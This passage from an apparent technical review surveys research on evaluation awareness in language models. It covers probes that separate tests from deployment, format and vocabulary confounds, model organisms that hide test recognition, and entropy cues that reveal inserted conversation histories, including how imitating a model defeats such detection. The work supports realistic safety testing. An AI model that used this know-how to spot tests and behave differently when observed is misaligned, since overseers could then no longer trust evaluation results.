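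The researcher trains one probe per layer and picks the layer with the highest AUROC on labeled prompts. A yes-or-no label also requires a threshold, commonly the one that maximizes Youden's J. J is the share of tests labeled correctly plus the share of deployment prompts labeled correctly, minus 1. If a threshold labels 80% of tests and 70% of deployment prompts correctly, J is 0.5. The researcher should measure final accuracy on prompts not used to train the probe or choose its layer and threshold. Ideally, these prompts also come from different datasets, since prompts within one dataset share a style.

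### Scoring a synthetic state

Suppose a tester has 150 real late states from a coding agent and 150 synthetic ones. The tester trains a probe on other material, scores all 300 states at the same kind of token position, and computes the AUROC, counting synthetic states as positive. A value of 0.5 means the synthetic states score no more test-like overall than the real ones, and a value well above 0.5 means they look more test-like. A value of 0.2 is also a mismatch, because the synthetic states then look less like tests than real use does. As with distance scores, the tester can set the acceptable margin by comparing different weeks of real use.

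This probe measures differences along only one direction, unlike a classifier trained on the real and synthetic states. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore means little unless the probe can detect tests in sessions of this kind. The tester can check this by scoring another group of late states, taken from sessions that are obviously tests, such as ones whose instructions announce an evaluation. If the AUROC between these and real states is also near 0.5, the probe does not work in this setting.

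Thresholds carry over less well than rankings. A threshold chosen on one-paragraph prompts may give every 80,000-token session the same label. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids this problem.

### Accuracy in open models

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied the recipe to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They built a probe at every layer for each of six sets of training contrasts, 480 probes in all. In the set that generalized best, each entry is a question, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, paired with the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. They took the activations from the letter of the chosen answer, A or B, and balanced the letters across the set so that the letter would not reveal the label.

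They chose the best layer for each set using 400 prompts from SAD, a dataset about what models know of their own situation. Half of the prompts were evaluations and half were ordinary requests. The six chosen probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. The highest-scoring probe was trained on SAD data, which gave it an advantage. The yes-or-no probe reached 0.816 at layer 23 without that advantage.

Choosing the best of 80 layers and reporting its score on the same prompts inflates the score, but only slightly here. On 400 prompts, the AUROC of a probe with no signal varies around 0.5 by about 0.03, so even the best of 80 such probes would usually stay below 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues also ran controls, in which random directions at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters scored 0.598. The probe therefore detects something beyond prompt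 length and special characters, but these controls don't rule out other features of format.

The researchers then used the probe to score four sets of deception tests. It labeled every prompt in an insider-trading set as test-like, along with 94.2% of a set about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 80.6% of a role-playing set and 37.0% of a set called AI Liar, whose entries are short and resemble real situations. The comparison set, Alpaca, scored clearly more deployment-like. Another language model wrote Alpaca's instructions, so the probe can classify synthetic text as deployment. The probe measures how much a prompt resembles a test, and a synthetic state may not resemble one.

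The content of the assistant's earlier turns also affected the score. In some of these sets, another model wrote both honest and deceptive conversations, and the deceptive ones tended to score as more test-like. A real session in which the model misbehaved might also score as more test-like, so a tester who compares synthetic misbehavior with ordinary real sessions could mistake the effect of misbehavior for a lack of realism.

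### Model size and the location of the signal

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, repeated the yes-or-no method on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law. They measured the signal as how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so an AUROC of 0.2 counted the same as 0.8. They left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because of its unusual layer patterns and suspected exposure to benchmark data. Qwen models also did not show the increase with size, so excluding them made the trend look more general than it was.

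*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each model family, and the trend disappeared. Its 11 models included six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Qwen's best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered to 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 as the models grew. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorized SAD.

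The best layer also varied between models. It was near the end of the network in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, but at a relative depth of 0.021 in the 14-billion-parameter one, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Vocabulary is a simpler explanation for the 14-billion-parameter result, and fits it better, than Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, which makes it available earlier. A relative depth of 0.021 is the first of that model's 48 layers, and Manek recorded activations as they entered each layer, so each vector there depends only on its own token. Averaging the vectors over a prompt gives a score that depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often, so the AUROC of 0.754 at that layer can reflect vocabulary alone.

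In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) analyzed 35 open models layer by layer. The best layer usually came before the midpoint, at a median relative depth of 0.46. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model produced their highest AUROC on SAD, 0.86, and the Llama 3.2 of that size also led Manek's comparison at 0.873. But when Manek asked that model directly whether prompts were evaluations, 50.8% of its valid answers were right. Across Nayan and colleagues' models, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how well the models themselves classified transcripts (correlation −0.11).

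A tester therefore can't assume that layer 23, taken from Nguyen and colleagues, is the right layer to probe, or that a probe will work on a large model because it worked on a small one. If probe accuracy peaks at the very first layers, the tester should check whether a simple word count does as well.

### The format objection

Nguyen and colleagues found that the prompts that scored most strongly as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements. Some math questions from real users also scored as tests. Both observations suggest that a probe may respond to how much a prompt looks like a benchmark. Benchmarks tend to use fixed templates, such as a question followed by four lettered options, while people type freely. If every test in the training data has a template and no deployment prompt does, a probe can label all of them correctly without any information about testing.

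Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two explanations with a two-by-two design that varied context (test or deployment) independently of format (benchmark template or casual text). The benchmark-style tests came from the standard question sets MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the casual tests were the opening lines of MuTual, a dataset of dialogue-reasoning problems. The casual deployment prompts were opening requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared. A language model produced the benchmark-style deployment prompts by rewriting suitable ShareGPT requests as exam questions while keeping their content.

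Devbunova then trained logistic-regression probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-style tests and casual deployment prompts, the contrast most earlier work had used. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as a test at layer 24.

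| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Benchmark | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Casual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as exam questions | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed format in every row. Its accuracy averaged about 51% over the four groups, no better than chance, even though it was almost perfect on the kinds of prompts it was trained on. The result was nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

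The benchmark questions were longer than the ShareGPT requests (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova matched the two length distributions before training to rule out length as the cause. When she rewrote casual requests in a formal academic tone without a template, almost none were classified as tests, so the cue was layout rather than formality. Some of the exam-style rewrites had also included answers by mistake. Removing the answers raised the share classified as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had reduced the measured effect.

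The paired probe's success is less conclusive than the standard probe's failure. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognize MuTual. The first line of a MuTual dialogue reads much like ordinary conversation, and it is unclear what in it would reveal a test. A stronger check would use casual tests from a dataset the probe had not seen. Neither probe classified any prompt from two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test, whereas Nguyen and colleagues, using a different model and probe, found that deception tests were classified as tests at high rates.

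Nayan and colleagues partly answer the objection. They trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on reworded versions of held-out SAD prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even when rewording cut one Gemma model's own accuracy at distinguishing evaluation and deployment prompts from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probe therefore did not depend on the original wording. But it may have relied on topic, which rewording preserves and which may differ between SAD's evaluation and deployment prompts. Probes trained on other material reached an AUROC of at most 0.86 on SAD, which suggests that training within a dataset lets a probe use cues specific to it.

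For long sessions, the equivalent of a benchmark template might be a tidy task description, tool results without errors, or a final message that presents a clear moral choice. A tester can build the same four groups from agent sessions by putting real sessions into the synthetic generator's format and known tests into the untidy format of production logs. A usable probe should give a reformatted real session about the same score as the original.

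### Checking a probe against known awareness

All of these accuracy figures are based on labeling each prompt by its source. A request from a real user counts as deployment even if the model treats it as a test, and a benchmark question counts as a test even if the model treats it as an ordinary request. A probe that perfectly tracked the model's own classification would be marked wrong in both cases.

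In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to show visibly when it recognized an evaluation. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. A second round of training suppressed any discussion of evaluation or the sign in the model's reasoning. The sign then served as a label for each response.

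The label worked roughly as intended. When an instruction identified the model as one of the invented family, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, 5.0% of answers to HarmBench and 14.8% of answers to real user requests. Adding that the session was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while adding that it was not an evaluation lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset tested.

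Donnelly and colleagues then fitted ten linear probes on the original Qwen model, applied them to the trained model's activations before the sign appeared, and measured how well the scores predicted it. The best probe was trained on the original model's reasoning, labeled by whether it mentioned a test. Its median AUROC across four datasets was 0.661. It scored 0.850 on the BBH reasoning problems and 0.794 on real user requests, but 0.527 and 0.512 on the other two datasets, where it was indistinguishable from guessing. The four directions made from contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, and all four fell below 0.5 on real user requests.

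The first word of each BBH prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. This may explain why one contrast direction reached an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH just before the model began to reason. At the start of the reasoning, the next position the researchers examined, the same direction scored 0.427.

These results don't show that every such probe fails on every model. The sign followed cues that a prompt was a test question but hardly followed suspicion about the purpose of a request. It almost never appeared on two sets of agent tasks, even when the instructions announced an evaluation, so the study has no useful labels for agent sessions. Fine-tuning may also have changed the direction that represents a test. Heidari and colleagues compared this direction in the base and fine-tuned versions of two Olmo models and found cosine similarities of only 0.72 and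 0.83, where 1 means identical. Still, a tester who builds a probe from a few contrasting sentences and applies it to unfamiliar sessions relies on the kind of transfer that failed here.

A model's written output can also be used to label test awareness, but few outputs show any. Heidari and colleagues had a judge model rate outputs from six models for awareness of a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed none. The correlation between probe scores and these ratings stayed below 0.19 at every layer. With so few positive cases, even a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only about 0.4. But in four of the six models, random directions correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as the probe did, so the results don't show that the probe tracks stated awareness in those models.

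### Dependence on token position

Whether a probe separates tests from real user requests can depend on which tokens it scores. Heidari and colleagues scored prompts by their last token and found that the probe separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models. In Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers but near chance in the rest. When they averaged the scores over all tokens instead, the probe also separated the prompts in Nemotron's middle layers. A tester who checked only the last token at a middle layer would have concluded that the model did not represent the distinction there.

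Scores are also harder to interpret when the probe is built at one position and applied at another. Nguyen and colleagues took their direction from the answer letter but averaged scores over the whole prompt. Manek, who followed a similar procedure, warns that the sign of the resulting score is hard to interpret, so a higher average need not mean a more test-like prompt. AUROC still shows how well the scores separate the groups, but the tester has to use labeled examples of the same kind to confirm whether high or low scores mean "test".

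In a long session, the activations at the last token may reflect mainly the latest tool result. Averaging over all tokens dilutes any single suspicious message, as it does for distance scores. The tester should choose which token positions to use before looking at the results. Most of this evidence comes from short prompts, and probes can also fail on long inputs for reasons unrelated to testing.

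### Measurements in system cards

Developers can run these measurements on their own models and compare the results with those from real traffic. They sometimes publish the comparison in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares probe scores on safety audits with scores on real sessions in which staff used the company's coding tool, Claude Code.

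Anthropic used three activation directions. The first was the difference in activations between two sentences, one describing the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and the other describing it as having a conversation. The other two came from contrasting prompts, one set about monitored and unmonitored outputs and the other about agents that behave differently when observed. For each transcript, the researchers sampled 300 tokens from the assistant's turns, took the highest score on each direction and averaged the three. The fixed sample size keeps the maximum comparable between long and short transcripts. The researchers then calculated the AUROC of this average for distinguishing audits from real sessions.

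The probes most clearly distinguished real sessions from audits that used invented scenarios and simulated tools. They could not distinguish real Claude Code sessions from audits derived from them. In the derived audits, an investigator model either continued from the opening of a real session or reconstructed an interaction from its content. This null result is more informative because the same probes could detect the invented scenarios. But an audit that continues a real session may share much of its text with that session, which would push the AUROC toward 0.5.

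The choice of real sessions also affected the comparison. Anthropic compared the derived audits with the original transcripts, which were off-policy for Sonnet 5, and the other audits with on-policy Claude Code sessions. The probes scored the off-policy transcripts as more test-like than the on-policy sessions, although both were real, so they might have separated the derived audits from on-policy sessions. When Anthropic instead asked the model to rate each transcript's realism, the off-policy transcripts seemed less test-like, and the derived audits became distinguishable. Anthropic also notes that probes may encode unrelated concepts, and that its internal sessions contain signs of internal use that could make the model more suspicious than ordinary customer sessions would.

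For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a broader method than a fixed probe. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 requires evidence that awareness influenced a specific choice, so transcripts below 6 can still contain awareness that had no visible effect. Without the same figure for real sessions, a tester also can't use the 43% to measure how unrealistic the audits were, because the method might give some real sessions high scores too.

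*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude recognized a test without mentioning it. The tester doesn't have to choose a contrast in advance, so the descriptions can suggest which cue in a synthetic state is responsible for a high probe score.

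### Rewriting prompts to raise the score

A tester may want to rewrite synthetic states that a probe flags as test-like until the probe no longer flags them. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of rewriting for 371 role-playing prompts in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*. They scored each prompt with the layer-23 probe from Nguyen and colleagues, treating high scores as deployment-like. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote seven versions of each prompt that were meant to sound more natural, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if none scored higher.

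The average score rose by about 30%. The share of prompts on the deployment side of the threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so nearly three quarters still counted as test-like. The researchers then gave the original and rewritten prompts to six models. On average, the share of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

Xiong and colleagues attribute these changes to evaluation awareness, but one of their examples suggests another cause, a change in the task. The original prompt asks the model to play an employee who is spreading rumors about a coworker, and to answer a colleague's question in character. In the rewrite, a user who wants to damage a coworker's reputation asks the model for advice. The probe score rose from 0.019 to 0.107, just above the threshold of 0.103, but a model could reasonably refuse to help with real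 harm while agreeing to act the part. The researchers checked all 371 rewrites by hand for the same intent, but prompts with the same intent can still set different tasks, as these two do.

The higher probe scores are weak evidence of realism because the procedure selects for them. No prompt can score lower after rewriting, and the best of seven versions will usually beat the original even if the versions differ only by chance. Randomly altered prompts passed the threshold 15.1% of the time, but Xiong and colleagues describe them as unoptimized, so that control doesn't show how much of the gain came from selection.

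Selection also favors whatever raises the score most easily. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent parts, true resemblance to deployment with a variance of 1 and irrelevant formatting with a variance of 3. The total has a standard deviation of 2, and the best of seven versions will score about 1.35 standard deviations above average, or 2.7 points. On average, only a quarter of that gain, about 0.7 points, comes from true resemblance, and the rest comes from formatting. A high score that was modest evidence of realism before the rewriting is weaker evidence afterward, because the tester selected for it.

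The results also depend on which model receives the prompts. The probe came from Llama 3.3 70B, and deceptive answers fell the most in that model, by 39 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the probe and the answers came from the same model. A rewrite that moves Llama's activations toward deployment may not do the same in Claude or GPT models, whose activations the researchers did not measure.

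A tester can still use a probe to improve synthetic states if the result is evaluated with a different measure. A second probe helps only if its training data does not share the first one's confounds. If both probes learned to detect exam formatting, both will score a rewrite without it as more realistic. A safer method is to rewrite one group of states using the probe, freeze the generator's instructions, and then generate a fresh group without selecting on any score. The tester can then compare the fresh group with held-out real sessions, using a measure that was not used in the rewriting.

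## How inserted histories differ from histories the model wrote itself

A synthetic state can get a deployment-like probe score even if another model wrote all of the assistant's earlier turns. Testers often build states this way. *Before You Continue* (2026), a safety benchmark for conversational assistants, gave thirteen models pre-written histories and had each generate only the final reply. In a real conversation, the model would have written the earlier replies too.

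Another model's turns can stand out even when every sentence is plausible. As a model reads text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes its own turns by sampling from these probabilities, whereas another model's turns come from different ones. Suppose a coding agent nearly always begins a status report with the test that failed, and the synthetic history begins each report with the file that changed. A human reader would accept either, but the agent gives the second opening a low probability. Over hundreds of turns, small mismatches like this add up to strong evidence that the agent did not write the history.

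Whether a model can use this evidence seems to depend on its training. Ackerman and Panickssery reported in 2025 that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably distinguish its own writing from people's, but the base version, trained only to predict text, could not.

### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

S = −ln p(token)

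Entropy is the average surprise to expect if the model picks the next token itself:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both quantities are in nats. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities spread out.

Suppose the evaluated model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first word has a surprise of 0.69 nats and the other two have 1.39 each, so the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.04 nats. If the evaluated model samples the word, its average surprise is also 1.04 nats. If another model samples the word with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the evaluated model's average surprise is 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.25 nats.

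However, foreign text is not always more surprising. If a second model always chose the first word, its text would have an average surprise of only 0.69 nats.

### Entropy on a model's own replies

Asvin G. and Lindsey had five open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. They then gave each model all five sets of answers and recorded the entropy of its predictions at every position. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If one set had been easier to predict than the rest, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that set, so the result must depend on the match between the model processing the answers and the model that wrote them.

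Among models of about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text than on other models' text. The same study found a much larger gap for Llama 3.1 70B, which had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. Those two sets of text also differ in format and kind of writing, so a tester should not expect a gap of that size from changing the author alone.

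Formatting also affects entropy. Llama's entropy on its own answers was lowest when they appeared in the assistant's turn, and the difference in entropy between its own answers and answers it hadn't written was also largest there. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on both kinds of answer.

The gap grew with model size across 11 models, but the foreign answers always came from the same five large models. For a small model, this meant also comparing a small model's writing with that of large models.

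Tests on successive versions of OLMo 3 32B show when the gap appears in training. The base model had no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, entropy was lower on the model's own text in the assistant's turn but higher in the other formats. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two replies, extended the gap to every format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it. A synthetic history that passes this check on an early version of a model may therefore fail on the released version.

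Low entropy does not prove that a model wrote a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion study, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various short texts. The model had very low entropy on famous passages it had memorized, but it almost never claimed to have written them. It claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and a base model's summaries with about the same probability.

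### How one token changes the next prediction

To find out how foreign text raises entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context, added a single next token, and measured the entropy of the prediction after it. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens and found an approximately linear relation:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy from one position to the next. The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, which is the token's surprise minus the expected surprise, divided by the expected surprise. The sensitivity a determines how strongly excess surprise affects entropy, and β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

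In the three-word example, suppose a is 0.5 and β is −0.3, which are illustrative values, not the study's fitted ones. If the most likely word appears, its excess surprise is (0.69 − 1.04)/1.04 = −0.33. The relative change in entropy is 0.5 × (−0.33) − 0.3 = −0.47, so entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.55 nats. After either of the other words, it falls only to 0.90. The next entropy averages 0.73 nats over the evaluated model's own choices and 0.83 over the other model's, so a single token from the other model leaves the evaluated model slightly less certain, on average, than one of its own.

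The sensitivity was similar in a chat model starting a reply, the same model reading web text, and a base model reading web text. β was near zero for web text but strongly negative for chat, so entropy fell in chat even after tokens of ordinary surprise. But all the chat measurements came from the very start of a reply, where the first word often settles how the reply will begin, so part of the negative β may come from that position.

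The researchers also altered Llama's activations to test what causes the change in entropy. Shifting them toward the pattern typical of high surprise raised the output entropy, and shifting them toward the low-surprise pattern lowered it. Similar shifts along the pattern that tracks entropy itself had almost no effect. The model's internal measure of surprise therefore appears to cause part of the change.

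The equation covers one step, and the effect may weaken over a long foreign passage. G. had Llama answer a question in character, for example as a pirate captain, then measured its surprise at the same answer under a plain assistant instruction. Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as under the original character instruction, but the ratio had shrunk by token 80. The tester should therefore measure surprise where the foreign text begins, as well as over the whole history.

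### Activations on own and foreign turns

Asvin G. and Lindsey also examined how Llama represents surprise and entropy. They grouped layer 21 activations by the level of each quantity and averaged each group, which gave a curve from low to high values. They then kept the model and chat format fixed and changed only the source of the assistant turns, using either Llama's own replies or replies from Qwen 2.5 3B. The curves from the two sources lay in nearly perpendicular directions.

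This result concerns only the directions in which activations move as surprise or entropy changes, and the activations as a whole may still be similar. The Qwen model was also far smaller than Llama, so its replies probably differed from Llama's in quality as well as authorship. Still, a linear probe measures activations along a single direction, so a probe for uncertainty trained on another model's transcripts may give misleading scores on the evaluated model's own.

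### The model's own words in a different context

A history can be off-policy even if the evaluated model wrote every word of it. Asvin G. and Lindsey took the opening of Llama's answer to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" when asked to describe haggis, and placed it at the start of an answer to an open request to think of a food. For all eight topics they tried, entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher than when the same words followed the specific request.

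A likely reason is that Llama tends to settle on a topic before it writes anything. In 50 sampled answers to each open request, its answers were concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model's. The inserted opening therefore usually conflicted with the topic Llama had already chosen.

Changing the system prompt can have a similar effect. When Llama wrote text under one persona and read it under another, entropy was higher than when the personas matched. So a tester who joins pieces of several real sessions, or edits the system prompt of a recorded one, can create the mismatch that reusing the model's own text was meant to avoid.

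### Asking the model whether text was inserted

A tester could ask the model whether someone inserted part of its history. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the model's answer depends on different information than the entropy effect does.

They told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to judge at the end whether they had. They then edited the cache, which stores vectors for each earlier token so that the model can use them when processing later tokens. They replaced the vectors for the user's request with those from a paired request. For example, the user would ask Llama to think of a food, and the answer would begin with the inserted words "Haggis is", but the cache would hold the vectors for a request to describe haggis.

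Before the swap, Llama reported an insertion with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. Afterward, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made Llama report insertions in answers it had written freely, for at least one timing in each of eight topics. The swap could change the verdict even when it began after the answer was complete. Llama must therefore compare the request with the answer when it gives the verdict, instead of relying on a judgment it made while writing.

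The researchers then split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the surprise and entropy directions did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. So in this task, the verdict can be that nothing was inserted even when the model's predictions still reflect an insertion.

A model's answers to other questions about authorship may still depend on entropy. G. shifted Llama's activations along an entropy direction while asking whether it had written a summary. The probability that it claimed the summary ranged from about 0.99 to 0.05, depending on the shift. But this probability rose and fell together for Llama's own summaries and for people's, so the largest shifts changed how readily the model claimed text without helping it distinguish its own summaries from theirs.

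The evidence on entropy comes from older open models and simple questions, and several of the experiments used only Llama. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that agent sessions alternate the model's own words with large amounts of tool output and file contents. They did not test the effect in such sessions.

### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues studied prefill awareness in newer models, many of them closed, but could observe only the models' behavior. They used trivial preferences because a model that refuses to continue a harmful transcript may be reacting to the harm, regardless of who wrote the transcript.

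GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions with two options, such as whether indie games or blockbuster games are better, and worded each one seven ways. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Eight models had enough of these questions, including Claude Opus 4.5 with 652. The researchers then inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. The text argued for or against the model's usual choice.

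The table shows how often Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that opposed its preference and how often it resisted that text. Detection means that the model, when asked afterward, answers that some of the text was not its own. Resistance means that its final choice differs from the inserted one, whether or not it identifies the insertion.

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detection |
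|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of inserted answer openings and never reported an insertion in untouched text, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and untouched text, was about 67.5%. Across all models, insertion types and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was 0.08, so neither measure predicts the other.

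Detection and resistance depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the insertion without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose by a factor of 4.7, with little effect on resistance. When the insertion argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32, but the odds of detection rose by a factor of only 1.7. Rephrasing made no difference to detection for Gemini 3 Flash.

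Resistance to inserted reasoning and detection of it can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and AI behavior, such as power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected openly, it usually criticized the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake.

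The detection rate for inserted reasoning is partly due to how the reasoning was inserted. The researchers could not write into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they opened a visible reasoning block in the answer. When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited unusual structure, mainly this visible block. A tester with access to the hidden reasoning might see a much lower detection rate.

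The wording of the question also affects how well a model detects inserted text. In a comparison of wordings, letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%, while a question that did not mention tampering lowered its accuracy. So a low detection rate under one wording doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Testers can make insertions harder to detect by imitating the model. When the writer of the insertions saw five of Opus 4.5's real answers beforehand, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answer openings, and from 9% to 0% for complete turns. The model's resistance to the insertions fell by less, so a history can pass a detection test and still fail to influence the model as its own history would.

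### Replaced turns in shared conversations

Each model got a different set of questions in the preference test. To compare models on the same material, Wang and colleagues built 2,772 test items from 198 existing conversations. In each item, they either left one assistant turn unchanged or replaced it, usually with text from one of six other models. The tested model then rated the chance that the turn came from a different source than the rest.

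Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76 and Opus 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5, so they generally rated the replaced turns as less suspicious than the originals. Results depended much more on which model rated the turns than on which model wrote the replacements.

None of the tested models had produced the original conversations, so this test measures whether a turn matches its neighbors, not whether a model can recognize its own writing. If a single model other than the one being tested wrote an entire synthetic history, no single turn stands out, so the AUROC of 0.80 may not apply.

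When asked only to continue these conversations, the models mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of continuations. Several could identify replaced turns when asked, but a tester who read the transcripts for complaints would conclude that the models had noticed nothing.

### What drives the answers in agent transcripts

To test longer material, Wang and colleagues collected coding sessions, simulated agent tasks and ordinary chats from six models, and asked each model whether the assistant's messages were its own. With a plainly worded question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the coding sessions but 52% on the chats. GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern, with 41% on coding and 74% on chats. A model with a general ability to recognize its own work would not have such uneven results.

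One cue was whether the task had succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim coding sessions as their own if the sessions ended in a working solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed one session by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had ended with a passing test, and wrote that it remembered the whole thought process. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones. If a synthetic set contains more failures than the real one, a model may answer differently on the two sets for that reason alone.

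This complicates a result from 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, such as an agent copying model weights without permission. In 88% of them, Opus 4.5 responded that the earlier turns were not its own. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved this way, so they could not measure how often it would respond the same way to its own misconduct. The 88% may therefore reflect disapproval of the misconduct as much as detection that the turns were synthetic.

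Hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages were another cue. OpenAI's server gives each message an identifier, which the testing software saved in a separate field. When the software sent the conversation to a different provider as plain text, it encoded the identifier and appended it to the message. Leaving these tags in shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on about 100 chat transcripts. On 47 coding transcripts, the shift was 8.5 points in the other direction, which is small enough to be chance.

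### Checking a synthetic history

The most direct check starts with late states that the evaluated model reached itself. Another model rewrites the assistant's prose in a copy of each state, leaving the user messages, tool results, commands and facts unchanged. The tester then compares how the evaluated model responds to the two versions. Both have the same task and outcome, so a difference in the responses cannot be due to one history being more successful than the other.

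Rewriting can itself leave traces. In the test with replaced turns, several models found paraphrased text slightly more suspicious than other replacements. The tester should therefore also have the evaluated model rewrite its own turns. Suppose the agent asks for permission before deleting a file in 40 of 100 original states, 41 of the states it rewrote itself, and 60 of those another model rewrote. The increase then comes from the other model's writing, not from rewriting in general. If the agent had asked in 60 states in each rewritten set, rewriting itself would be the more likely cause.

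With an open-weight model, the tester can also measure excess surprise on the assistant's turns. The average should be close to zero for text the model sampled directly from its predicted probabilities. Many products make likely tokens even likelier when they sample, which pushes the average below zero, so the reference histories should use the same sampling settings as the product.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, avoids part of the problem by collecting fresh test transcripts from each model it evaluates. But it takes most of its agentic coding transcripts from a collection that covers several model families. If a model wrote the test transcripts but not the real-use transcripts, a classifier can separate them based only on which model wrote them. Replayed production logs carry a similar risk when an earlier model wrote the assistant's turns.

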